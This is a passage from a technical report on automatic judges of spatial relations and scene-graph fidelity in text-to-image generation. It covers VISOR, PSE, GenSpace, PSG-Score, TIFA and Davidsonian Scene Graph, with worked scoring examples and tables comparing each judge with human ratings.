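VISOR is therefore OA multiplied by conditional VISOR. A fourth measure, VISOR_n, is the share of prompts for which at least n of the four pictures are correct. This measure is useful because a user can often choose the best picture from a set.

| Generator | OA (%) | VISOR (%) | Conditional VISOR (%) |
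|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | 3.4 | 2.0 | 59.1 |
| CogView2 | 18.5 | 12.2 | 65.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | 29.9 | 18.8 | 63.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 47.8 | 30.3 | 63.2 |
| DALL-E 2 | 63.9 | 37.9 | 59.3 |

DALL-E 2 has by far the highest VISOR score, but only because it draws both objects more often. Its conditional score is lower than CogView2's and almost the same as GLIDE's.

All of these conditional scores are close to chance. The prompts for each pair use "left" as often as "right" and "above" as often as "below", so a generator that ignored the relation would score about 50%. Gokhale and colleagues also checked whether equivalent prompts, such as "a cat above a dog" and "a dog below a cat", led to the same arrangement. For DALL-E 2 they did 48% of the time, no more often than expected by chance.

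### How a missed object becomes a relation error

*Benchmarking Spatial Relationships in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), another version of the VISOR paper, includes an example with 16 images. Five lack at least one object, six show both objects but in the wrong relation, and five are correct. The VISOR score is 5/16, or 31.25%. Conditional VISOR counts only the 11 images that contain both objects, so it is 5/11, or 45.45%.

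Now suppose the detector misses one object in one of the five correct pictures. VISOR falls to 4/16, or 25%, and conditional VISOR falls to 4/10, or 40%, although the generator made no additional mistake. If the detector instead misses an object in one of the six pictures with the wrong relation, VISOR doesn't change and conditional VISOR rises to 5/10, or 50%.

With many pictures, such errors can cancel out in the conditional score. If the generator is perfect and the detector finds each object 90% of the time, independently of the other, the detector finds both objects in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pictures. VISOR and GenEval's position score would then both be 81%, while conditional VISOR would be 100%.

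The conditional score is fair only if the detector misses objects equally often in pictures with the right relation and pictures with the wrong one. If a generator tends to merge the two objects when it gets their relation wrong, the detector will miss an object in many of those pictures. The score excludes pictures with a missed object, so it will be too high.

### VISOR's human check

To test VISOR, Gokhale and colleagues had three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers answer seven questions about each picture, using 1,000 pictures from each of four generators. The workers' answers ranked the generators in the same order as VISOR did. On individual pictures, the automatic results matched the workers' answers in 73% to 80% of cases for object accuracy, 77% to 89% for VISOR and 75% to 77% for conditional VISOR, depending on the generator.

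As with GenEval's position task, the agreement figures for VISOR make it look more reliable than it is, because most of the pictures fail. If people passed about as few of CogView2's pictures as VISOR did (12%), a judge that failed every picture would also reach 88% agreement. The conditional figures should be a better guide to the centroid rule, and they suggest that it was wrong about a quarter of the time.

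Some of these errors must come from unclear pictures. All three workers chose the same relation for only 23% to 48% of the pictures, depending on the generator. They also reported merged objects in 32% of DALL-E 2's pictures. An animal that appears as a pattern on a suitcase, for example, is neither left nor right of the suitcase.

### A suitcase under a table

The centroid rule can also give the wrong result when the picture is clear and the detector finds both objects. Kamath and colleagues mention a suitcase under a table, and the formula shows when GenEval would mark a correct picture of this scene as wrong.

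Suppose the table's box is 300 pixels high and the suitcase's is 220, and both boxes end at y = 500, where the floor is. The table's centre is at y = 350 and the suitcase's is at y = 390. To count as "below" the table, the suitcase's centre would need a y greater than 350 + 0.1 × (300 + 220) = 402, so the picture fails. When both boxes end at the same height, the formula rejects any suitcase at least two-thirds as tall as the table. For a table 75 cm high, the limit is 50 cm, which rules out an ordinary cabin suitcase standing upright. If the suitcase is further back than the table's front legs, its box is higher in the picture, and some shorter suitcases fail too.

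Without the margin, the basic rule accepts this picture, but it would also accept a suitcase standing in front of the table. It can also misjudge wide objects. Rezaei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), in *Why Settle for Mid*, show a picture in which VISOR wrongly accepts "a dog to the right of a tree". The tree spreads across much of the scene, so the centre of its box is to the left of the dog, even though the dog isn't to the right of the tree.

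Their alternative, PSE, uses the outlines of the objects. Imagine picking one random pixel from each object. For the relation "right of", PSE is

PSE = max(0, P(A's pixel is further right) − P(A's pixel is further left))

The score is 1 if every pixel of A is to the right of every pixel of B, and 0 if A is as much to the left as to the right. The other directions work the same way. Suppose 60% of the table's visible pixels are in its top, which is higher than the whole suitcase. The other 40% are in the legs, and a random suitcase pixel is lower than a random leg pixel about half the time. The probability that a random suitcase pixel is lower than a random table pixel is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and PSE is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This passes the threshold of 0.5 that Rezaei and colleagues use.

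PSE agreed with people more closely than the older judges VISOR and T2I-CompBench did on 2,000 generated pictures, which three people had labelled as correct, wrong in relation or missing an object. Its Spearman correlation with people, which measures how well two rankings match, was 0.726, compared with 0.551 for VISOR and 0.437 for T2I-CompBench. As a yes-or-no judge, PSE was right on 88.9% of the pictures, VISOR on 76.5% and T2I-CompBench on 74.7%. VISOR was more likely to accept a wrong relation, while T2I-CompBench was more likely to reject a correct one. On a subset with more overlap between objects, PSE's Pearson correlation with people was 0.582 and VISOR's was 0.241.

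PSE also uses a newer detector than VISOR and T2I-CompBench do, so the new formula may not be the only reason it performs better. A quarter of the pictures came from a generator that Rezaei and colleagues had steered with the same probability measure, which could affect the comparison. Still, the large difference on overlapping objects is what one would expect if relying on box centres caused the errors.

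### "In front of" and "behind"

Box centres don't show which of two objects is nearer to the viewer. *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) adds prompts with "in front of", "behind" and "hidden by" to T2I-CompBench. It checks the resulting images using boxes from the detector UniDet and a depth model, which estimates how far away each part of the picture is. An object counts as in front of another if it is nearer on average and the IoU of the two boxes is above 0.5.

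The overlap condition seems too strict. If a dog sits in front of a sofa, its box may lie entirely inside the sofa's box but cover only a fifth of it. The IoU is then 0.2, well below the threshold, even though the dog is in front.

An experiment by Rezaei and colleagues shows how much such an overlap condition can matter. They generated 32 pictures per prompt and kept the one with the highest PSE, which for these relations also uses estimated depth. The generator's score rose from 43.1% to 63.7% when they compared only depths, but from 28.5% to just 33.2% when they also required an IoU of 0.2. T2I-CompBench's own score rose from 35.7% to 37.1%. Selecting pictures by estimated depth partly explains the gain in the depth-only comparison, but most of that gain disappeared when overlap was required.

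*ComposeAnything* (2025) calls the T2I-CompBench measure "inaccurate and overly punitive" and uses GPT-4.1 as the judge instead. It cites Huang and colleagues' own finding that a change to Stable Diffusion 2 raised the human score by 3.6 but slightly lowered the automatic score.

Judges also differ in where they measure depth. *REVISION* (2024) extends VISOR to "in front of" and "behind" by reading the estimated depth at the centre of each box. For a bicycle or a chair, that point may fall in a gap and give the depth of the background instead. *T2V-CompBench* averages the depth over the pixels inside the object's outline, which should avoid this error.

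### "Left of" from an object's own viewpoint

Even with depth, "left" in a prompt can be ambiguous. If a person faces the viewer, the person's left is on the right side of the picture. Ghosh and colleagues told their annotators to judge positions from the viewpoint of someone looking at the flat image, so GenEval's agreement with people applies only to that reading.

A generator can score well on GenEval's position prompts but poorly on other spatial relations. *SpatialReward* (2026) reports a score of 0.76 for Qwen-Image on GenEval's position prompts. On the paper's own benchmark, the same generator scores 0.32 for three-dimensional relations and 0.07 for the direction objects face.

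### GenSpace: rebuilding the scene in three dimensions

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GenSpace*, built a judge for such cases by combining several specialized models. Grounded-SAM finds and outlines the objects, Depth Anything estimates their distance in metres, and OrientAnything estimates which way they face. Two more models, WildCamera and PerspectiveFields, estimate the properties of the camera. With this information, the program can turn each pixel into a point in three-dimensional space. For a simple camera with focal length f (in pixels) and image centre (u₀, v₀), a pixel (u, v) at depth Z has the coordinates

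X = (u − u₀) × Z / f and Y = (v − v₀) × Z / f

Suppose the prompt is "from the person's perspective, the dog is to the left". The program places the person 4 metres from the camera, facing it, and the dog 1 metre to the right of the person as the viewer sees them. The person's left is the viewer's right, so the relation is correct, although the centroid rule would reject it. If the person had their back to the camera, the relation would be incorrect with the same positions.

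The program then turns its measurements into a score from 0 to 100. A picture with a missing object gets 0, so the score can still be wrong when the detector misses an object. A relation gets 100 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. An object's direction gets 100 if it is within 30° of the requested one, and the score falls linearly to 0 at 45°. An error of 39°, for example, gives 100 × (45 − 39) / 15 = 40. A distance gets 100 if its error is at most 33%, and the score falls to 0 at 44%. If a prompt has several requirements, the program multiplies their scores.

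Three annotators collected and labelled 900 pictures, 100 for each of nine sub-domains, to compare this judge with people. Half the pictures came from text prompts and half from image editing. The labels were "correct", "partially correct" and "incorrect", in roughly equal numbers, so guessing would give about 33% agreement. Wang and colleagues also asked vision-language models to score each picture from 0 to 100. The table shows percentage agreement with the human labels.

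| Sub-domain | GenSpace | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 87 | 58 | 49 | 45 |
| Direction of one object | 86 | 56 | 45 | 53 |
| Viewpoint with several objects | 86 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Relation from the camera's view | 96 | 76 | 83 | 92 |
| Relation from an object's view | 73 | 50 | 42 | 45 |
| Relation without a viewpoint ("back to back") | 56 | 48 | 46 | 44 |
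| Object size | 65 | 67 | 49 | 52 |
| Distance between objects | 71 | 47 | 58 | 69 |
| Distance from the camera | 66 | 52 | 53 | 48 |
| Average | 76.22 | 56.44 | 53.22 | 55.78 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in an additional test, averaged 56.78%, slightly more than Gemini.

For relations from the camera's view, which are closest to GenEval's position prompts, o3 is only four points behind GenSpace. With 100 pictures, that difference could easily be chance. The gap is much larger for relations from an object's view and for the direction objects face. GenSpace has its lowest agreement on relations such as "back to back", probably because it has to estimate the directions of two objects and an error in either can make the result wrong.

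#### Did the three classes put the vision-language models at a disadvantage?

To compare the 0–100 scores with the human labels, Wang and colleagues counted a score of exactly 0 as "incorrect", exactly 100 as "correct" and everything in between as "partially correct". This probably lowered the measured accuracy of the vision-language models. A score of 95 for a correct picture, for example, counted as "partially correct". A model that ranked all the pictures perfectly but never used 0 or 100 would have an accuracy of only about 33%.

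GenSpace's own scores reach 0 and 100 much more easily, because every direction within 30° scores 100 and every missing object scores 0. But its range for partial scores is narrow, so it may give too few "partially correct" verdicts, which would also lower its agreement.

The conversion can't explain the whole pattern. Under the same rule, o3 reached 92% on relations from the camera's view and 45% on those from an object's view, so it must have given scores of exactly 0 or 100 to many of the pictures in the first group. It may have given more scores in between on the harder questions, but it probably made more mistakes too. Asking the models for one of the three labels directly, or fitting the cut-offs on a separate set of labelled pictures, would give a fairer comparison. Until then, the 20-point gap between GenSpace and Gemini is best read as an upper estimate.

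### Newer vision-language models in 2026

The models in that comparison date from 2025 or earlier. Some test results from 2026 are considerably better, but those tests use other pictures and questions, so they can't show whether newer models have caught up with GenSpace.

*Order Is Not Layout* (2026) studies how the order of objects in a prompt affects their placement. It compares four small open models with human labels on 2,400 outputs from nine generators, using three classes, as GenSpace does. Agreement with the human labels depended heavily on the model, even among models of similar size. Qwen3-VL-8B reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, InternVL3-8B 0.72, Llama 3.2 11B 0.62 and LLaVA-Critic 0.47.

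*DifFRACT* (2026) used the larger Qwen3.6-35B to label 960 pictures from an experiment on spatial composition. The model's kappa was 0.69. Its average agreement with individual annotators was 0.72, close to the 0.74 between annotators, so it labeled these pictures nearly as well as another person would have.

Models can still overlook errors that a prompt doesn't mention. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) gave GPT-4o pairs of images, one physically consistent and one altered so that its geometry no longer made sense. GPT-4o scored how well each image matched the same description, and the consistent image got the higher score in only 50.1% of pairs. This is partly because of what GPT-4o was asked, since both images may fit the description, and GPT-4o is also an old model.

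*MindView* (2026) tests whether generators can draw a scene from several viewpoints. Three experts and a vision-language model rated the outputs of four generators on 210 samples. In 194 of these (92.4%), all three experts ranked the generators in the same order, and the model's ranking matched theirs. The generators probably differ enough to make ranking easy, since the experts agreed so often. The model also gave every generator a lower spatial score than the experts did, so its scores would understate how many pictures people would accept.

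## PSG-Bench: comparing a whole extracted graph with the prompt

GenEval and VISOR detect the objects named in a prompt and check their positions. They can't detect actions, such as a bird fixing a lamp, and they usually ignore objects the prompt doesn't mention, such as an extra dog. *Leveraging Panoptic Scene Graph for Evaluating Fine-Grained Text-to-Image Generation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a judge that addresses both problems. The judge, called PSGEval in the abstract and PSG-Score elsewhere, extracts a graph of the image, including attributes and actions, and matches it against a graph of the prompt. The judge comes with PSG-Bench, a set of 5,000 prompts.

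The prompts average 113 words, compared with 8 in GenEval. GPT-4o wrote 2,000 of them from templates, often with odd combinations such as an iced bear walking in a library. The other 3,000 are detailed captions of COCO photographs. For each caption, raters looked at two generated pictures and discarded the caption if both matched it. The scores therefore measure how generators handle difficult requests, and would probably be higher on everyday prompts.

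Each prompt has its own graph, which GPT-4o drafted and human annotators corrected. PSG-Score therefore needs human work on every new prompt, but not on the generated images.

### Outlines from one model, relations from another

A panoptic segmentation model first outlines the objects and background regions in the picture. For the synthetic prompts, this is the open-vocabulary model FC-CLIP. The object names in those prompts come from the 133 panoptic classes of COCO and the 150 classes of ADE20K. ADE20K's classes include lamps, sofas and cushions, so this judge can check for a lamp, which is not among the classes of GenEval's detector.

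For the captions, Deng and colleagues use kMaX-DeepLab, a closed-vocabulary model that performs better on COCO's 133 classes but can't label objects outside them. For example, one prompt in the supplement to *Leveraging Panoptic Scene Graph for Evaluating Fine-Grained Text-to-Image Generation* describes two people cutting a red ribbon in front of two flags, and neither ribbons nor flags are among those classes.

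The program then draws the outlines on the picture and gives it to GPT-4o, which lists the objects, attributes and relations in JSON. Unlike a classical scene-graph generator such as Neural Motifs, GPT-4o isn't limited to a fixed list of 50 predicates. It can also report attributes other than colours. For a picture of a bear in an apron making a pizza, GenEval's colour check returned only "brown" and "red", while GPT-4o also reported the apron.

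About 5% of GPT-4o's outputs aren't valid JSON, and Deng and colleagues leave the corresponding pictures out of the evaluation. A longer graph has more places for a syntax error, so crowded pictures are probably left out more often.

### Graph edit distance for the dog, the sofa and the lamp

To match the two graphs, PSG-Score uses graph edit distance (GED), the lowest total cost of turning one graph into the other. The allowed edits are inserting, deleting or relabelling a node or an edge:

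GED(G₁, G₂) = min Σ c(e)

The sum is over the edits e in a sequence that turns G₁ into G₂, c(e) is the cost of edit e, and the minimum is over all such sequences. If every edit has cost 1, the distance is the smallest number of edits needed.

In the example from the start of the report, the prompt has the nodes dog, sofa and lamp and the triplets (dog, on, sofa) and (lamp, left of, sofa). The extractor returned dog, sofa, cushion and (dog, in front of, sofa). Three edits turn the extracted graph into the prompt's:

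1. Relabel the cushion as a lamp.
2. Relabel "in front of" as "on".
3. Insert a "left of" edge from the lamp to the sofa.

The distance is 3, the minimum number of edits. Deleting the cushion and inserting a lamp, instead of relabelling the cushion, would bring the total to 4.

This treats the cushion as a failed attempt at the lamp, although the two may have nothing to do with each other. If the picture had no cushion at all, the distance would still be 3, because inserting a lamp adds as much to the distance as relabelling the cushion. The unrequested cushion therefore adds nothing while the lamp is missing, but it would add 1 if the lamp were there and both relations were right. A developer can't tell from the distance alone how many objects the generator added or left out.

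The distance also depends on the size of the graphs. Three edits are a lot for a prompt graph with five items, but would be a minor fault in a picture generated from a 113-word prompt.

The distance depends on the cost assigned to each edit. If relabelling a node cost 2.5, deleting the cushion and inserting a lamp would have a lower total cost, and the distance would be 4. The costs could also depend on meaning, so that changing "couch" to "sofa" would cost 0 and changing "cushion" to "lamp" would have a high cost. In NetworkX, the Python library that Deng and colleagues use, inserting or deleting an edge costs 1 by default. Relabelling an edge costs 0 unless the user supplies a rule for comparing edges. With that default, changing "in front of" to "on" would add nothing to the distance, which would be 2.

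#### Why large graphs take so long

Finding the exact distance is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for all large graphs. The nodes of two three-node graphs can be matched one-to-one in only six ways. With ten nodes in each graph there are about 3.6 million ways, and with fifteen about 1.3 trillion, before counting insertions and deletions. A good program can rule out most of these early, but the NetworkX documentation still warns that the exact calculation is often slow and suggests functions that approximate it.

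The library also lets the user set a time limit. A search that stops early may miss the best match, so a correct picture of a crowded street could lose points. This rarely happens with short prompts, but PSG-Bench's long ones can easily mention ten objects.

### From a match to a score

Deng and colleagues use the edit distance only to decide which items in the two graphs correspond. The score itself is an F-score, the harmonic mean of these two measures:

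precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of matched nodes and edges. FN is the number of unmatched nodes and edges in the prompt's graph. FP is the number of unmatched edges and unmatched foreground nodes in the picture's graph.

In the example, the dog and the sofa match, so TP is 2. The lamp and both requested relations have no match, so FN is 3. If the cushion is in the foreground, the cushion and the "in front of" edge are both false positives, so FP is 2. That gives a precision of 2/4, a recall of 2/5 and a score of 0.44, the same score as under the rule of Anderson and colleagues. If the cushion is in the background, precision rises to 2/3 and the score to 0.50.

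#### Synonyms and near-synonyms

To allow for synonyms, the program turns words into vectors with the language model BERT and accepts a pair if their cosine similarity is above 0.5. It compares relations the same way. If "in front of" is similar enough to "on", TP is 3 and FN is 2, and the score is 0.67 with the cushion in the foreground or 0.75 with it in the background. The same extracted graph can score from 0.44 to 0.75, depending on the word vectors and where the cushion is.

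Deng and colleagues checked the 0.5 threshold on 100 pairs of words from their attribute vocabulary, which is little evidence of how well it works for relations. Language models learn from the contexts in which words appear, and "left of" and "right of" appear in almost the same contexts, so their vectors may well be close. If they are close enough to pass the threshold, a lamp on the wrong side of the sofa counts as correct. Deng and colleagues also regard "on" and "above" as equivalent in most cases, but a lamp above a table may be hanging from the ceiling.

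The score could also miss wrong colours. The formula counts only nodes and edges, and attributes such as colour belong to nodes, so a brown bear in place of a white one lowers the score only if the whole node fails to match.

### Should an unrequested object cost points?

Deng and colleagues criticize earlier judges for ignoring extra objects. If someone asks for a cat and gets a cat and a dog, a judge that checks only for the cat will pass the picture. But penalizing every extra object would mark pictures down for ordinary scenery, such as trees behind the cat. They therefore use BiRefNet, a saliency model, to separate the foreground, meaning the parts of a picture that stand out, from the background. Only extra objects in the foreground count against the picture.

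Saliency measures prominence, and a prominent object can be welcome even if the prompt doesn't mention it. Someone who asks for "a photo of a bench" may not mind a person sitting on it, and a pan that stands out in a picture of a kitchen still belongs there. Penalizing extra objects is easier to justify for PSG-Bench's captions, which are detailed and leave less for the generator to fill in. For short prompts, recall alone is often a better measure of whether the user got what they asked for.

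Extra relations have no such exemption, because the formula counts every unmatched edge as a false positive. Suppose a picture shows exactly the requested dog, sofa and lamp, and the extractor lists both requested relations but adds (dog, near, lamp) and (sofa, right of, lamp). Both additions are true, and the second restates a relation from the prompt. But if the program finds no match for them, TP is 5 and FP is 2, so precision is 5/7 and a perfect picture scores 0.83.

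Such deductions might explain why, on GenEval's short prompts, FLUX.1-dev gets a PSG-Score of only 0.64 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large only 0.65. In the audit by Kamath and colleagues, people accepted 73% and 77% of the same generators' pictures for these prompts. If every correct picture scored 1, the averages for comparable pictures would be at least 0.73 and 0.77. The two studies used different pictures and may have averaged differently, but differences of about ten points suggest that PSG-Score takes points off many correct pictures.

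### Five generators in the same order as people put them

Three people rated each picture from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the prompt. The table shows their average ratings for five generators, alongside the automatic scores on PSG-Bench.

| Generator | People | PSG-Score | Precision | Recall | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 3.9 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 3.6 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
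| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| PixArt-α | 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 2.3 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

DALL-E 3's precision and recall give a score of 0.68, so the published 0.64 is probably a misprint. DALL-E 3 ranks first with either score.

PSG-Score ranks all five generators in the same order as people do. Five generators can be ordered in 120 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck. GenEval ranks Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large first and gives FLUX.1-schnell the same score as DALL-E 3, although people rated those two 1.6 points apart.

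This comparison used GenEval far outside what it was designed for. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o label each long prompt with the GenEval skills it involved, such as counting or position, and then computed the share of those skills that a picture passed. GenEval's detector could still recognize only 80 object classes. The comparison shows that GenEval can't judge pictures made from long prompts, but it doesn't show that PSG-Score would do better on short ones.

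Single pictures are harder to judge than the order of five generators. Deng and colleagues compared the automatic scores with people's ratings on a random quarter of the data. The Spearman correlations were:

| Difficulty of the prompt | PSG-Score | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Medium | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Hard | 0.54 | 0.16 |

PSG-Score's correlation with human ratings falls much less than GenEval's as the prompts get harder. A correlation of 0.54 still leaves a lot of disagreement, and some of it shows in the 15 scored pictures in Deng and colleagues' supplement. The only picture that people rated 5 scored 0.80, and those rated 4 scored between 0.58 and 0.67. But one picture rated 1 scored 0.45, more than both pictures rated 2 (0.33 and 0.36).

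### Checking the detector and the extracted relations

Deng and colleagues also tested parts of the pipeline separately, on random samples of 25% of the generated pictures.

To test the detector, people drew boxes around the objects. PSG-Score's segmentation models had a higher mean average precision than GenEval's Mask2Former on pictures from every generator tested. Deng and colleagues attribute this to the larger vocabulary, and the result confirms that a larger vocabulary helps on these prompts. A comparison limited to the 80 shared classes is needed to tell whether the newer models are also better at finding dogs and buses in generated pictures.

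Human raters scored how correct the extracted attributes and relations were. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2-VL-7B both reached more than 85% agreement. Tests on photographs can't provide this evidence, because the photographs' labels are incomplete. The result for Qwen2-VL-7B suggests that a small open model could replace GPT-4o, which would let researchers keep the same extractor for years.

With 85% agreement, a long graph can still contain several mistakes. If each item has an 85% chance of being right, a graph with 20 items will have three errors on average. If the errors are also independent, only about 4% of such graphs will have none. A graded score like PSG-Score can tolerate a few errors, but a judge that failed a picture for any mismatch could wrongly reject it because of a single error.

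The ratings also can't reveal relations that GPT-4o failed to extract. Suppose a picture correctly shows ten requested relations and GPT-4o lists six of them. The raters approve all six, so the extractor appears perfect. PSG-Score counts the other four as false negatives, which lowers the generator's score even though it drew them correctly. To measure such omissions, people would have to mark which items in the prompt's graph the picture shows and compare those marks with the extracted graph. This would also reveal requested items that GPT-4o listed but the picture doesn't show.

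### What happens when the extractor sees the prompt

The last kind of error is a particular concern because GPT-4o has the prompt as input when it extracts the graph. Deng and colleagues ask it to write the scene graph "for this caption" while considering the outlined picture, so its input includes the answer that would count as correct. They also report that GPT-4o tends to answer yes to questions about a picture, and give the example of an ordinary bear that it accepted as "iced". The same tendency could lead it to copy "iced" from the prompt into the graph.

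There is still a good reason to show it the prompt. *SGA* (Wu, Wu and Tsuruoka, 2024) tested three ways of extracting the picture's graph for a similar judge, Scene Graph Alignment, on 800 generated pictures with human ratings from 1 to 5. Pairwise accuracy is the share of picture pairs that the judge and the human ratings put in the same order, with ties counted too.

| Extractor | Pearson correlation with people | Pairwise accuracy (%) |
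|---|---|---|
| Classical scene-graph generator | 0.125 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o, shown only the picture | 0.210 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o, also shown the prompt's graph | 0.421 | 60.5 |

Replacing the classical generator with GPT-4o helped less than showing GPT-4o the prompt's graph. Wu and colleagues explain that a picture contains much more information than a prompt, so two graphs written independently are hard to compare. An extractor given the prompt's graph can match its level of detail and use similar words.

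The higher correlation doesn't rule out copying. If GPT-4o wrongly listed a tenth of the missing objects as present for every generator, all the scores would be too high, but their order might hardly change. A direct test would use objects known to be absent, as with open-vocabulary detectors, for instance by giving GPT-4o the prompt for a different picture.

The instructions may also matter. Wu and colleagues tell GPT-4o to leave out anything that isn't perfectly visible and not to deliberately match the text, while the PSG-Score instructions contain no such warning. In one example, for the prompt "A man in a green suit leaning over a laptop", GPT-4o returned a man with a green shirt "using" a laptop, so it didn't just copy the prompt. But in the same answer it described the "leaning over" relation as clear and gave the picture 5 out of 5.

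### Partial credit in Scene Graph Alignment

Wu and colleagues compare the graphs by text similarity rather than edit distance. They compute the similarity between each node in the prompt's graph and each node in the picture's, then find the pairing with the highest total. They do the same for the edges. This assignment problem has fast exact solutions, so the method can handle large graphs. It uses no threshold, so a near-synonym gets most of the credit instead of all or none. Unmatched items in the picture don't lower the score, which measures only how much of the prompt the picture covers.

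Partial credit gives some points for a cushion in place of a lamp, much as edit distance did. The rule for direction causes a more serious problem. Two graphs may represent the same relation in opposite directions, so the program swaps the subject and object of an extracted edge if the names then match better. If the prompt is "a horse riding a man" and the extractor correctly finds (man, riding, horse) in the picture, the program swaps the edge to (horse, riding, man). This is identical to the requested triplet, so the wrong picture gets full marks for the relation.

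The final score is partly protected against this because it combines the graph score with GPT-4o's overall rating of the picture. The combined score has a Pearson correlation of 0.582 with human judgments and a pairwise accuracy of 64.5%. The overall rating alone has a correlation of 0.575 but a pairwise accuracy of only 54.6%, probably because a five-point scale produces many ties. The graph score alone reaches 0.444 and 60.6%. Adding it to the overall rating therefore raises pairwise accuracy by about ten points but barely changes the correlation. VQAScore, the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the prompt, does better than the combined score on both measures (0.664 and 71.5%), though it can't identify the missing lamp.

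### Exact overlap in SG-Adapter

The overlap scores that Shen and colleagues used to test SG-Adapter are the strictest of the three designs. GPT-4V receives only short lists of allowed names, not the prompt.

| Judge | What the extractor receives besides the picture | How words match | Effect of extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSG-Score | Outlines and the prompt | Similarity above a threshold | Lower the score if in the foreground |
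| Scene Graph Alignment | The prompt's graph | Partial credit for similarity | None on the graph score |
| SG-Adapter's overlap scores | Lists of allowed names | Exactly | Lower the object score |

The allowed predicates include both "is above" and "is under". If the prompt has (ball, is above, table) and GPT-4V writes (table, is under, ball), the description is correct but the triplets don't match, so the IoU for that relation is 0. A program could avoid this by converting every "is under" to "is above" and swapping the subject and object. Unlike the swap in Scene Graph Alignment, this conversion keeps the meaning.

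Exact matching of whole triplets is still useful for catching wrong pairings, such as the cake in the wrong hands. When Shen and colleagues removed the part of their add-on that ties each word of the prompt to its own triplet, the triplet score fell from 0.623 to 0.316, while the object score fell only from 0.812 to 0.742 and the score for relation words from 0.753 to 0.668.

They could not afford the API calls to run GPT-4V on the large validation sets for all the generators they compared, so on those sets they reported mainly image-quality scores such as FID.

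## Questions built from the graph: SGScore, Davidsonian Scene Graph and Soft-TIFA

A judge can take the graph of the prompt and ask a vision-language model about each node and edge, without extracting a graph from the picture. For "a dog on a sofa, and a lamp to the left of the sofa", there would be five questions: is there a dog, is there a sofa, is there a lamp, is the dog on the sofa, and is the lamp to the left of the sofa? The score is the share of answers that fit the prompt. This avoids matching two graphs, and each failed question corresponds to a specific fault. But because every question mentions something the prompt asked for, the expected answer is usually "yes", so a model biased towards "yes" will pass faulty pictures.

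### TIFA's questions and answers

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-3 to write the questions. GPT-3 splits the prompt into elements such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and writes two questions for each, along with the expected answers. For the word "three" in "a photo of three dogs", the questions are "are there three dogs?" (yes or no) and "how many dogs are there?" (1, 2, 3 or 4). Another language model, UnifiedQA, answers the questions from the prompt alone, and TIFA drops any question where its answer differs from GPT-3's. People checked 1,000 of the remaining questions and found seven unreasonable.

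A visual question answering (VQA) model then answers the questions from the picture. With N questions, the score is

TIFA = (number of answers that match the expected ones) / N

Hu and colleagues compared this score with people's ratings of 800 generated pictures. The Spearman correlation was 0.60, against 0.33 for CLIPScore.

Hu and colleagues also had people answer 1,029 of the questions, using 126 pictures. The best VQA model, mPLUG, gave the same answer as people 84.5% of the time. When mPLUG's answer differed from the expected one, the picture really was wrong in more than three-quarters of cases. GenEval did much worse on Gemini's pictures, where most of the failures it reported were false alarms. But the generators that Hu and colleagues tested made far more mistakes than Gemini does, and when real mistakes are common, a less accurate judge can still have a low share of false alarms.

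### Skipping the colour of a missing dog

Suppose the prompt is "a brown dog on a sofa" and the picture shows an empty brown sofa. A VQA model may correctly answer "no" to "Is there a dog?" but still answer "yes" to "Is the dog brown?" *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that such contradictions were common. It also criticized earlier methods for asking about two things at once ("is there a blue motorcycle?") and for asking the same thing twice, which gives part of the prompt too much weight.

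Their Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) takes its name from the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work on meaning inspired the idea of splitting a sentence into the smallest statements that can be true or false. It differs from an ordinary scene graph, because its nodes are questions and its edges show which questions depend on which. A language model turns the prompt into short tuples, turns each tuple into a yes-or-no question, and lists the dependencies. For the brown dog on a sofa, the result is:

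1. Is there a dog?
2. Is there a sofa?
3. Is the dog brown? (Ask only if 1 is "yes".)
4. Is the dog on the sofa? (Ask only if 1 and 2 are "yes".)

For the empty sofa, the judge uses only the first two questions. If the skipped questions count as failures, the score is 1/4. A judge that used all four and got the mistaken "yes" about the colour would give 2/4. If the model misses a dog that is in the picture, the rule turns that single mistake into three failed questions out of four.

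Three experts checked the questions for 30 prompts and found that 96.5% of DSG questions asked about only one thing, compared with 78.5% for TIFA, and that 97.5% were unique, compared with 65.4%. Scores based on DSG questions also usually correlated better with human ratings. With Google's VQA model PaLI, the correlation was 0.57 for DSG questions and 0.43 for TIFA questions, though with InstructBLIP, TIFA questions did slightly better (0.46 against 0.44). Details of the set-up can matter as much as the choice of method. For TIFA questions with mPLUG, Cho and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.35 on the same 160 prompts for which Hu and colleagues report 0.60.

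The answers were less reliable than the questions. On pictures from three generators, PaLI agreed with people on 73.8% of the DSG questions. Agreement was 83.6% for colours, 82.6% for whole objects, 78.3% for spatial relations and 70.3% for actions. It fell to 67.4% for counts and 13.7% for written text.

### SGScore

Chen and colleagues start from a scene graph instead of a sentence. Their benchmark, Scene-Bench, combines the MegaSG dataset with a score called SGScore. The judge is Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and it answers two kinds of question:

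- For each object, a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a sports ball in the image?"
- For each relation, a multiple-choice question. For a person and a sports ball, the options might be "kicking", "throwing", "holding" and "no visible relationship".

Object recall is the share of the graph's objects that Gemini finds, and relation recall is the share of relations for which it picks the right option. SGScore is a weighted average:

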